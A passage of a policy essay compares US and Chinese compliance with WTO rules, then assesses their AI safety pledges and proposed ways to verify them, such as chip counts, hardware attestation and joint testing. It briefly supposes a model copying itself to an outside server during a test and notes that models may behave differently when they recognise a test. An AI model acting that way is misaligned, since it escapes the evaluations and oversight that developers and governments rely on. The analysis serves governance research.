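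MOFCOM also reports that the United States had blocked the appointment of appeal judges 88 times by June 2025, while 130 members wanted to fill the vacancies. Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time* has since reported the 100th block. By mid-July 2025, the cut-off date for MOFCOM's report, Washington had not paid its WTO dues for 2024 or 2025, and the WTO had moved much of its training for poorer members online or cancelled it.

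MOFCOM is less careful about China's own conduct. It writes that WTO rules forbid members to penalise one another without authorisation, but that principle also counts against China's retaliatory tariffs on American goods. MOFCOM calls this retaliation a defence of legitimate interests, which is roughly how Washington describes its own tariffs.

Much of MOFCOM's report draws on American statutes, presidential orders and studies by American institutions such as Yale University. Nearly all of these are public, while American officials investigating China often have to rely on what companies will tell them. MOFCOM can therefore document American breaches more easily than Washington can document Chinese ones, so a longer list of proven American breaches does not mean that the United States commits more of them.

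MOFCOM has also begun to use a procedure much like Section 301. On 27 March 2026 it opened two investigations, one into American measures that disrupt supply chains and another into measures that impede trade in green products. It has extended both until 27 December (Yang, 2026, *China extends trade barrier probes into US actions to Dec. 27*).

### A charge that a panel upheld

In its 2025 report, MOFCOM called the domestic-content rules in American clean energy tax credits a prohibited subsidy, and on 30 January 2026 a WTO panel agreed. Jingyuan Zhou, a law scholar at Chongqing University, describes the ruling in *Talk the Talk and Walk the Walk*.

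The credits came from the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022. They cut taxes for companies that build clean power plants or sell electricity from them, with a bonus if the project uses only American steel and iron and a set share of American manufactured parts. Suppose a solar farm costs $100 million and the bonus is worth 10 percent of that. Its owner would pay up to $10 million more for American materials, so a Chinese supplier could lose the sale even with a lower price.

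China had also challenged a tax credit for electric cars, but dropped that claim after Congress in effect ended the credit. The United States did not contest that the remaining bonuses broke WTO rules. It relied only on the exception for measures that protect public morals, as it had in the case over its Section 301 tariffs. It argued that China had come to dominate renewable energy through unfair competition, forced labour, theft and coercion, practices Americans consider wrong.

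China accepted that moral rules against forced labour and theft qualify for the public morals exception, but argued that Washington's real concerns were economic. The panel found that the United States had not shown that its moral standards on unfair competition or coercion covered the Chinese conduct it complained of. Presidential orders favouring American subsidies weakened the US claim that it considers state support immoral.

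The panel also found that the US government had not designed the bonuses to protect public morals. The bonuses' legal texts gave economic and security aims, and a power company might buy American steel just to collect the money. The panel told the United States to withdraw the measures by 1 October 2026.

Beijing welcomed the ruling. USTR said the ruling "only underscores the serious doubts" Washington has about the WTO's ability to regulate trade in a world of large imbalances. Jingyuan Zhou thought the United States would very likely appeal to the WTO's defunct Appellate Body, which would keep the ruling from being adopted, and was unlikely to withdraw the credits.

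China had an obvious interest in the result, but its accusation was correct. The other side's decision not to dispute the breach is stronger evidence of the accusation's accuracy than anything in MOFCOM's report. The ruling does not show whether the ministry's other charges, which range from farm subsidies to export controls, are correct.

### Four ways to keep score

The two governments often argue as though one figure or slogan could prove which one keeps its word. In November 2026, 25 years after WTO members decided to admit China, the US-China commission that advises Congress posted that "years of engagement and pressure failed to change Beijing's approach". Global Times' *Shanghai signs deals, Washington signs sanctions* (2026) answered with $85.45 billion of intended deals at a Shanghai trade fair and a 23.6 percent rise in Chinese imports over ten months. The commission named no broken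 promise, and the trade figures don't show whether China kept its promises, because imports can rise even when a country breaks them.

In the 2021 ASEAN Post article *Is China's WTO Record Really That Bad?*, the economist Shang-Jin Wei counted 47 WTO complaints against China since 2001. That was 12.2 percent of the total, compared with 28.4 percent for the United States. Those shares imply about 109 complaints against the United States. The table adds figures from Wei, MOFCOM, Bown and the legal scholar Weihuan Zhou.

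| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints received, 2001–2021 | 47 | About 109 |
| Cases lost | 12 adverse rulings carried out by October 2021 | 9 adverse rulings appealed into the void by June 2025 |
| Second complaints on the same or a similar matter, 2001–2021 | 2 | 15 |
| Promises unmet (examples) | 43% of the Phase One purchase target | Tariff ceilings exceeded in 2025; WTO dues unpaid in mid-2025 |

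Wei overstates the case in concluding that other members regard China as only half as likely as the United States to have broken the rules. Many governments have hesitated to sue China because they feared retaliation or lacked evidence, while American laws and duties are easy to find. The 47 complaints against China also covered only 34 separate matters.

Counts of lost cases have a similar bias, which helps explain the perfect American record against China up to 2018. The table's entries for lost cases also can't be compared as totals, because the American entry omits the rulings that Washington accepted.

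The second complaints are better evidence because they concern what a government did after a ruling. About 4 percent of the complaints against China led to a second complaint, compared with about 14 percent for the United States. MOFCOM, using a wider definition and a longer period, finds that 28 of the 164 complaints against the United States since 1995 led to disputes over whether it had complied, and that the WTO authorised retaliation in seven. Both counts favour China, as does Weihuan Zhou's review of Chinese cases.

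But a second complaint usually requires a first ruling, so this measure leaves out promises that nobody has litigated, such as those China made on state firms. A country that hides its breaches well could get a perfect score.

Counting unmet promises would measure compliance more directly, but someone would have to decide what counts as one promise. China's commitments range from a three-day licensing deadline to letting markets set prices. The American tariffs of 2025 could count as one broken promise or as thousands, since the United States has a separate tariff ceiling for each kind of product. The count would also give a late translation the same weight as a year of illegal duties.

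On this evidence, the United States has the worse record of obeying WTO rulings and, since 2025, of keeping its tariffs within its WTO ceilings. China is weaker on its subsidy reports and its promises about state firms and prices, where a foreign government can rarely prove a breach.

### What a review by the whole membership adds

Any WTO member can take part in the Trade Policy Review of another, so no single rival controls it. At China's ninth review, in 2024, members asked more than 1,500 questions and 72 members spoke, some on behalf of groups, according to the WTO's *Concluding remarks by the Chairperson*.

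The chair reported that members welcomed China's opening of manufacturing to foreign investors and its part in negotiations on fishing subsidies. They also expressed "considerable scepticism" about how complete its subsidy reports were, and many thought its subsidies distorted world markets. Some criticised its use of trade measures for political ends, and several wanted it to stop claiming a developing country's privileges in the WTO. Some called China's intellectual property rules lenient, while others commended recent reforms.

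The review shows that others share Washington's doubts about Chinese subsidies and state firms. If the United States had been alone in complaining, Beijing could more easily have attributed the criticism to rivalry. The praise in the review is also useful, because USTR specifically asks for unresolved problems.

China also cooperated more than it had in the special review after its accession, when it refused for years to answer questions in writing. In 2024 it answered in writing every question it had received by the deadline and had a month to answer the rest. This may be partly because it could no longer object that it alone had to undergo the procedure.

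The chair did not rule on any of the criticisms. The chair attributed them to "some", "several" or "many" members, so an outsider cannot tell how many governments made a complaint or whether they were American allies. For example, some members said that Chinese officials were informally encouraging companies and other bodies to buy fewer imported high-tech goods. The chair recorded this claim without saying which officials were involved, what they had said or how the members knew. China can respond to such a claim in its written answers, but the review has no inspectors to test it.

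## What the United States and China have pledged on AI safety

China's WTO accession package ran to more than 800 pages, and its trading partners could sue it over the binding parts. The American and Chinese governments' promises to each other about AI safety would fit on a single page and are not subject to any tribunal or formal review. AI companies in both countries have made longer promises.

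### What companies promised in 2024

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, counts sixteen signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Each promised to set red lines, or levels of risk that its models should not reach, and to decide in advance what to do if a model reached one. The companies also promised to attack their own models in search of severe dangers (red-teaming) and to be open about what the models can do.

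Only one Chinese company, Zhipu, signed in Seoul, although the organisers had approached others. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed a separate set of Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, announced the commitments.

Singer thinks the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one, since both promise red-teaming and openness, sometimes in identical language. The Chinese commitments are more detailed on protecting data and critical infrastructure, and they cover open-source models, but they put much less weight on red lines. Singer suggests that Beijing did not want to appear to be overregulating AI after its earlier crackdown on technology companies.

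A company that signed the Seoul commitments but has set no red lines has plainly broken its promise. Once it has set some, a breach is harder to establish because the company itself usually measures its model against them. The Chinese text would be even harder to apply because it calls for "appropriate" safety measures in open-source projects, and engineers could disagree in good faith about what that means.

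Both sets of commitments are voluntary. The Chinese set may carry more weight in China, because the industry alliance that led the work takes guidance from the industry ministry. The alliance's working groups made recommendations in 2019 and 2020 that became a basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

### How well companies have kept their word

*Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a 2025 commentary in AI Frontiers, reported that compliance with the Seoul commitments was patchy worldwide and that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled theirs. Because "patchy" describes companies from all countries, it doesn't show how many American signatories had complied. A Chinese company could have published its red lines since then.

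In July 2025 the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a government-backed network of research institutes, reissued the Chinese commitments with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks. DeepSeek had signed the first version but was missing from the second, so it was unclear whether the company still stood by its promise. The same month the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks, along with tests of Chinese and foreign models. The framework and tests showed that a Chinese institution could do such work, but not that the companies were doing it.

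The main official tester in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a briefing from mid-2026, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have agreed to let CAISI evaluate advanced models. The agreements are voluntary, so the companies can withdraw. In June 2026 officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its evaluation reports while the government carried out a new executive order on frontier AI. Washington may therefore know more about American companies' compliance than it publishes, while Beijing has to rely largely on public information.

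ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both said they were slowing their companies' AI development. The Seoul commitments asked companies to plan for this sort of restraint. But a chief executive who slows down out of general caution can later choose to speed up again, whereas a red line is supposed to hold even when the company would rather continue.

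China, unlike the United States, requires developers of large models to undergo security assessments and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering a generative AI service to the public. The agency also controls online information, so its approval may be better evidence of how a model answers political questions than of whether it could help someone build a weapon. CnAISDA does not test models, though several of its members do. In 2025 it had no staff or budget of its own.

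### Human control of nuclear weapons

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In mid-2026 Asia Society still called this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

The statement covers the two governments and their nuclear forces, not AI companies. A system that could order a launch on its own would violate it. But the statement would probably allow a system that classified radar signals as incoming missiles and gave a president four minutes to respond, even though the president might do little more than confirm the system's output.

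The phrase "affirmed the need" is also weaker than "will not". No joint body monitors compliance with the pledge, and outsiders can't inspect how either country would decide to launch. The pledge was probably easy to make, because neither president had an obvious reason to let a machine decide.

The Geneva talks did not continue after the American administration changed in January 2025. Asia Society blames their staffing. Diplomats and White House officials ran the American side, and China sent officials from its foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, so neither delegation came from an institution with both technical expertise and authority over frontier models.

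### Two accounts of each summit

President Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, and each time AI appeared differently in the two governments' accounts.

| Summit | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | No matching statement on an AI dialogue by mid-2026 | A new AI dialogue, listed as a formal outcome |
| Washington, September | A "Super Intelligence" dialogue, with an exchange "by November 2026", and a channel for "SI incidents" | An AI dialogue, with a round in November, and a channel for AI incidents |
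| Shenzhen, November | Human involvement in military decisions, "minimum guardrails" and joint safety rules | Xi's call to prevent AI risks and keep AI under human control |

Asia Society takes Washington's silence after the Beijing summit as an early sign that the two governments were not equally prepared. Trump may also have been wary of a dialogue that sounded like regulation. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reports that on the morning of his September talks with Xi, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same.

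China's account of that day's talks leaves a different impression. Yicai's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈（新华社）* (2026), which carries a report by the state news agency Xinhua, says Xi proposed continuing the dialogue, jointly preventing the misuse of AI and keeping the technology under human control. It also reports Trump saying that AI concerns the future of humanity and that the two countries should cooperate more on it. The two sides' accounts could both be accurate, since a leader can favour talks and oppose new rules, but people who read only one would have expected a different agreement from those who read only the other.

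### The dialogue and the incident channel

After the Washington summit, the White House said the United States and China had "established" a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and had agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The seventh of the eight points in Xinhua's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026) ("China and the United States Reach Eight Points of Consensus") is similar.

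The White House also said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" (SI) in place of "artificial intelligence", but Xinhua's list keeps the ordinary Chinese term for AI. The Trump administration uses the two terms interchangeably, so the difference may be harmless. But most researchers reserve "superintelligence" for systems that far exceed human abilities, and a government that wanted to avoid reporting an accident could claim that the model involved was not superintelligent.

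Beijing had already announced the dialogue in May, and a similar one had met in Geneva two years earlier. Mark Cohen uses the term "regifting" for promises of what a government already does or owes, and it partly fits here. The incident channel and the date for the next exchange were new.

That date was the only deadline in the AI pledges, and it's hard to say whether the governments met it. Xinhua said the next round would be in November. The Korea Times interpreted the American wording as referring to the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen that month, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who handles both the AI talks and the trade negotiations, said that meeting would advance the dialogue. If a conversation between presidents counts, they met the deadline. Neither published text required a session for officials to compare safety tests, which would have been more useful.

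On 10 November, Bessent described the channel as a direct line for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents. He also said the two sides expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He described this exchange as an expectation rather than a commitment, and the Chinese list does not mention testing.

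The published texts do not define an incident, name the offices at either end of the line or set a deadline for reports. Suppose a Chinese company's model copies itself to an outside server during a test and engineers delete the copy within an hour. For a report to reach Washington, the company would have to tell a ministry, and officials would have to decide that the incident was serious enough to pass on. If Washington learned of it six months later from an engineer, it could complain that Beijing had been uncooperative but couldn't point to a rule Beijing had broken. WTO subsidy reports at least have a standard questionnaire and a due date.

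Refusing to set up the channel would be a clear breach, but the pledge sets no deadline, so it would be arguable whether even a long delay was a breach. Only the two governments monitor compliance, each watching the other. Xinhua's report on the Shenzhen summit does not mention the channel.

Separately, the two armed forces agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible, according to Xinhua. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

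### What the presidents agreed in Shenzhen

The largest gap between the two accounts came after the meeting of 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that SI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

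These are two different promises. A drone that chose and attacked a single truck without human approval would break the first but perhaps not the second, since attacking one truck is probably not a major action. "Involved" is also vague. An officer who approves 200 targets in a minute is involved in the decision, though he can't have examined them.

Trump made broader claims. He told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" on AI and that they "didn't get into the definition", as quoted in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day he told reporters that the two had agreed to draw up AI safety rules together, according to *特朗普表示与习近平主席就制定人工智能领域的共同安全措施达成一致* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. His position had shifted somewhat since September, but on the day of the summit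 he also said he opposed strong AI regulation.

The Chinese version comes from the Xinhua report of the meeting, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026). In its one sentence on AI safety, Xi says the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to prevent AI risks and to make sure that AI always stays under human control. This is Xi's view of what should happen, not something the two leaders agreed on. Yang and Wang do not mention military decisions or guardrails. They list one agreement between the leaders, to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, but do not say whether the plan will cover AI.

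Beijing's silence doesn't prove that Xi refused. He may have agreed in general terms and seen no need to publish it, or Bessent may have described a polite exchange as a pledge. In the dispute over Section 15 of China's WTO Accession Protocol, the two sides at least disagreed about the same sentence. The reported AI pledge has no shared text, so Washington could not easily accuse the Chinese army of a breach, and Beijing could say it had never made the promise.

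Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. If it binds anyone, it binds the armed forces, which no outside body monitors. The two presidents were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Who can answer for a company

The presidents made the 2026 pledges, but companies build the most capable models. A promise about those models means little unless each government can control its companies and the other can tell when a company's actions are also the state's. Washington and Beijing litigated a similar question about banks and steel mills for more than ten years.

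The Chinese state has put a good deal of money into the AI industry. Singer mentions an $8.2 billion national fund for AI investment. Funds backed by the city of Hangzhou and others invested in Zhipu in 2025, and Shanghai offers AI companies vouchers towards the cost of compute, the chips and data centres that run their models. According to Asia Society, the Chinese military has had teams since 2018 that look for commercial breakthroughs and connect them with military users, and their activity is visible in Chongqing, Xi'an and Shenzhen.

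American companies mostly raise private money. Stargate, the data centre venture that Trump announced in January 2025, is funded by OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle. But the US government is a customer and sometimes a part-owner. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and the next month the government agreed to take a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel. Since 2024 the Energy Department's nuclear security agency and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting to assess the risk that they could help spread nuclear weapons.

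These ties are weak evidence of who controls a company. Asia Society reports that the Commerce Department used export control law to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, over fears that adversaries could get around its safeguards. The government did not need to own any of Anthropic to do this. Anthropic had also been in a dispute with the Pentagon despite a defence contract. A city fund that owns 5 percent of a Chinese developer might have no idea what the developer's next model can do.

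Under the WTO Appellate Body's test, a state shareholding or a defence contract alone would not make a developer a public body. That test would be too narrow for AI pledges, because a company that writes targeting software for an army has no governmental authority, yet its design choices could determine whether a human is really involved in an attack. The Seoul signatories are responsible for their own pledges, but in Shenzhen nobody said whether the presidents were also speaking for their armies' suppliers.

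Both governments also divide responsibility among many agencies. Asia Society calls the result an "expertise-authority gap". In the United States, CAISI understands frontier models but cannot stop a release. The executive order of June 2026 set up classified tests of cyber capabilities and encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days' access before release, but they can decline. So to keep a promise to Xi that American companies would test their models in some agreed way, Trump would need the companies' consent, a new law, or another creative use of export controls.

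Xi has more formal power over companies, but his negotiators do not share it. China's foreign ministry speaks for the country on AI but cannot give orders to the army, the security services or the ministries that oversee industry. A Chinese diplomat may therefore make a sincere promise that never reaches the officials who would have to carry it out. The same is true of an American diplomat's promise about the Pentagon.

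### Why each side doubts the other

Bessent said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American laboratories to keep their lead. Asia Society also cites American concern about Chinese intrusions into critical infrastructure and about distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a better model's answers. These fears directly affect the safety talks. Chinese researchers argue that they can't assess a model's safety without access to it. This is a reasonable technical point, but in Washington it can sound like a request for American technology.

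Beijing's doubts start with the American drive to win the AI race. Trump told reporters in September that "whoever wins with AI wins", as ABC News reported. Three days before the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. According to Asia Society, close cooperation between the US government and American laboratories can strengthen Beijing's belief that the laboratories are becoming part of the national security state. Evaluations that reassure Americans about a model's safety can look like military preparation to Beijing.

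Chinese officials say that each country should develop its strengths without guarding against the other. In *开辟大国相处正确之道 书写中美关系历史新篇* (Liu 2026), Foreign Minister Wang Yi accuses unnamed forces in the United States of stretching the idea of national security to cover ordinary trade. He was explaining the leaders' agreement to build a relationship on "respect, fairness and reciprocity", and he takes fairness to mean that neither side seeks a one-sided, absolute advantage.

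The White House used the same three words, and Lianhe Zaobao's *习特二会”明确建设性战略稳定关系* (2026) counts the phrase among five points on which the two governments' lists fully agree. But Bessent wants to preserve an American lead in AI. If Washington tightens chip controls again, Beijing can say Washington has broken the agreement, and Washington can answer that it never accepted Wang's definition.

Bessent argued that the military understanding has "nothing to do with competition". That is more convincing for nuclear weapons than for drones or air defence. An army that waits for a human to approve each shot may lose to one that doesn't, so each side has reason to suspect that the other will drop the rule in a war. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but value AI so highly for competition that it is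 "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

The same suspicion could discourage both governments from using the incident channel. A Chinese official deciding whether to report a dangerous failure would have to consider that Washington might cite the report to justify further chip controls. An American official who reported one would be telling China's security services which weakness to look for.

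## How an AI pledge could be checked

The American and Chinese governments have so far had to take each other's word on AI safety. For several years researchers have been working on ways to check such pledges with evidence that the side making the pledge does not control. Most of their proposals concern data centres, because training one of the most capable models takes thousands of specialised chips running for months. Those chips are easier to count than the government favours to companies that trade officials have to track.

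### Declarations and chip counts

Checking would begin, as at the WTO, with a report by the party under scrutiny. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, propose that companies confidentially declare their large clusters of AI chips and what they used them for. A foreign government or an international body would then have to answer four questions:

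1. Did the company really do the computing it declared?
2. Did the declared models, data and code comply with the rules?
3. Did the declared clusters do any large job that the company left out?
4. Does the country have large clusters that nobody declared?

A cheat has to get past only one of these checks, so the weakest one sets the strength of the whole system.

One way to look for undeclared jobs is to compare the computing a company declares with the most its chips could have done. Suppose a cluster of 20,000 chips runs for 90 days, which makes 43.2 million chip-hours. The company declares a training run that took 30 million and customer service that took 10 million, leaving 3.2 million. If each chip does 10^15 useful operations a second, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 28 million chip-hours, so the remainder is too small to hide one. Foreign governments can't check Chinese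 steel subsidies this way, because no fixed total limits how much help a city can give its mill. The check is reliable only if the chip count and the figures for the declared jobs are accurate.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes tracking chips from the factory to get an accurate count, rather than searching for secret data centres, because few companies can make advanced chips while developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. This could start immediately if governments let the inspectors in.

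A more technical check would roughly locate each chip by timing its replies to signals from servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. The chips would probably need better protection against tampering than they have now.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already carries out treaty inspections in part of China's nuclear industry alongside Chinese regulators, as the essay *Local detours on a narrow path* points out. Beijing therefore doesn't reject inspection in principle, though it may be less willing to admit inspectors to a data centre that also serves the army.

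### What staff could tell

Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new technology. Under the RAND proposal, inspectors would meet employees regularly and in person, ask only questions on an agreed list, accept anonymous reports and perhaps pay rewards. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini, so a hidden project of that size would have many more potential witnesses than the perhaps three people who heard a Chinese official hint that a company would get a licence sooner if it shared its designs.

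*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford-led survey by Harack, Trager and colleagues, argues that checks based on staff are quick to set up but too unreliable for an agreement to depend on them alone. A government could keep a violation within a small, loyal group, and automation may reduce the number of people a developer needs.

Intelligence services can also look for violations without the other side's permission. The IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. But a government may be unable to show others the evidence its spies collect, and other countries then have to trust an accuser that is a rival of the accused.

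### Hardware that attests to its own use

Some AI chips can already produce signed statements about what they have run. Secure boot allows a chip to start only with approved system software, and Confidential Computing lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without either seeing the other's. Nvidia and Huawei have both built or announced versions of these features, but Baker and colleagues expect that a capable state could hack the current ones. Better features would take years to reach most data centres, since manufacturers would have to design and sell new chips. Beijing and Washington would also have to trust features in each other's chips.

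Other proposals leave the chips unchanged and add devices around them. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (2026) describes one such design. In outline, a device on the network records the data that passes between chips and computes a fingerprint of each record, a short code that would no longer match the record if anyone altered it afterwards. Inspectors later pick records at random and check them in a facility with no outside connection.

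Random sampling reduces the number of records that need to be checked. If 2 percent of the records were false, a random sample of 200 would have about a 98 percent chance (1 − 0.98^200) of including at least one false record. If only one record in a thousand were false, the chance would fall to 18 percent, so the method is better at detecting widespread violations than rare ones.

The two surveys differ on how soon such devices could be ready. Harack and colleagues think a few months of focused work might be enough to design, build and install some of them. Baker and colleagues note that precise checks might need a sensor for every chip, which would mean millions of devices, and that nobody has fully solved how to work out from outside what a chip is doing.

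The pilots so far are small. Amodo, a hardware company that builds verification systems, is testing network devices on one rack of Nvidia chips, according to its mid-2026 post *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. A startup, Lucid Computing, runs a testbed where a government-funded team tries to defeat the methods and publishes the failures as well as the successes. The published failures will probably be more informative than the companies' own descriptions.

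### Tests that neither side can copy

Testing a rival's model is also difficult because the developer won't hand over the model and the tester doesn't want to reveal the questions. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both governments build and guard. One side's model and the other's secret tests would go in, and only the results would come out. Lawfare describes the underlying cryptography, which lets a government confirm that the right program ran on the right data without seeing the data. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried a small version with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software.

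The inspectors also need to know that the company releases the same model they tested. Fingerprints can help with that, but they don't make the tests themselves any better. Scher and Thiergart describe the science of evaluating models as still in its early stages. Dong (2026) adds in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that models may behave differently when they recognise a test, and concludes that checking has to be continuous.

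Even companies in the same country find mutual testing hard to arrange. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models. Anthropic did give deep access to METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. A foreign government would be unlikely to accept a conclusion without seeing that kind of evidence.

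Harack and colleagues rated several kinds of agreement by how well governments could verify them. The table's second column roughly matches their categories to what the United States and China have pledged.

| Kind of agreement | Nearest US-China pledge | Verifiable now | After five years of serious work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing knowledge of AI risks | The AI dialogue | Yes, within political limits | Yes, within political limits |
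| Detecting and handling AI emergencies | The incident channel | No | Maybe |
| Regulating computing in data centres | None | No | Yes |
| Regulating AI-enabled weapons | Human involvement in military decisions | Very limited | Limited |

The two governments have therefore made pledges mostly in areas where checking is hard, and none in the area where the technical prospects for checking are best. In November 2026, twelve researchers from China and Western countries published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which sorts verification methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based ones. They found that the methods vary in maturity and that practical arrangements will need more research, testing and talks with officials and industry.

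A determined state could evade any of these tools. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) examines ten methods and describes possible ways to evade each. Most proposals therefore combine several, so that a government that evades one might still be caught by another.

### Which trade problems the tools would solve

These tools best address the problem of **self-reporting**. The European Union, the United States and China already require some AI developers to report on their own systems, but the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that self-reporting can't replace outside checks. Inspectors could use chip counts, power readings and random sampling to check an AI declaration in a way that nobody can check a WTO subsidy report. A treaty could also penalize states that refuse to answer. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can presume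 a violation when a state refuses to cooperate, much as the US Commerce Department does when an exporter won't answer its questions.

Monitoring devices cannot resolve vague wording in a pledge. A machine can record that a model completed 12 of 50 dangerous tasks, but people have to decide whether 12 is too many. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticises an American framework for frontier AI for using "severe risk" to trigger several legal duties without defining the term. It adds that the United States passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022 but four years later had not settled which incidents must be reported. Washington and Beijing would have to agree on a definition of an AI incident in two languages.

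Hidden government support matters less for AI, because an inspector who counts chips doesn't need to know who paid for them. A Chinese city fund could own part of the data centre, or the Pentagon could be its main customer, and the chip-hours would be the same. But chip counts wouldn't reveal that a ministry had quietly told a company to skip a test. Baker and colleagues suggest making cloud providers and governments responsible for reporting violations on their territory, so a government that failed to report one would itself be at fault. This rule would avoid some of the argument over whether the state was responsible for an act, which dominated the steel and banking cases.

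Inspectors could partly protect engineers who talked by interviewing everyone on a project, because being interviewed would not make anyone stand out. By contrast, a company that submits evidence under the American system for trade complaints has to put its name on a public version of its submission. No interview schedule can protect an engineer whose own government is determined to find and punish the source of a leak, and the United States and China both punish people who reveal state secrets.

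The tools could also speed up fact-finding, but they can't replace a judge. Baker and colleagues list responses of increasing severity to ambiguous evidence, from a request for clarification through a focused investigation to a temporary pause of a cluster or a partial penalty, but somebody must still decide when to move from one to the next. The IAEA reports violations and leaves enforcement to governments. Under that arrangement, Washington and Beijing would judge each other, as under the Phase One deal.

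### One promise rewritten

If the two governments promised to "test frontier models for dangerous abilities before release", a company could ask its model ten questions on the morning of the launch and claim to have complied. The table gives a version of this pledge that an outsider could check.

| Element | Wording |
|---|---|
| Object | Any AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any materially changed version of it |
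| Threshold | The company may release the model only if it completes at most 5 of 50 agreed tasks in attacking computer networks and at most 5 of 50 in making biological weapons |
| Evidence | A joint team runs the tasks in a jointly secured facility and records the scores and the model's fingerprint, which must match that of the released model |
| Deadline | The other government receives the scores at least 30 days before release, notice of any material change within four business days, and answers to its questions within ten days |
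| Responsible party | The company submits the model. The government of the country where it has its headquarters sends the notices and answers for any breach, whoever owns the company |

Two of the numbers come from existing proposals. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2025) proposes reporting and independent tests for training runs above 10^26 operations, and the American advocacy group ARI proposed the four-day rule for changes that developers disclose. The other numbers are only examples.

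If a company in Hangzhou releases a covered model on 1 June and Washington has received no scores by 2 May, China is in breach. Nobody has to show what the company intended or whether the state controls it. The same rule would apply to a company in San Francisco, but Washington would first need a law requiring government tests, which American developers can currently decline.

Borderline cases would be harder to check, because a company might declare a training run of 0.9 × 10^26 operations, just under the limit, and outside measurements might be too rough to disprove it. The parties could require companies to report any run of at least half the limit, without testing models below the limit. They would also have to decide whether testers try the model with its safeguards on or off, because the scores could differ widely. And they would need to define "release" to include use inside the company,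 or a developer could use a dangerous model internally for as long as it liked and never have it tested.

Choosing the tasks would be the most political part. Dong, who works at Tsinghua University in Beijing, complains that American institutions largely write the standards by which American firms' products count as safe, and that terms such as "frontier threshold" also serve as industrial policy. Each government could write half the tasks and keep them secret until the test. Sharing the writing would answer part of the complaint, and secrecy would stop developers from training their models on the questions.

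The figure of 10^26 would also go out of date as developers learn to get more from the same amount of computing. A yearly expiry date would force the parties to revise it, but the clause should state which figure applies if they fail to agree. Section 15 of China's Accession Protocol had an expiry date, and governments argued about what applied afterwards.

### Forty-two months and twelve doublings

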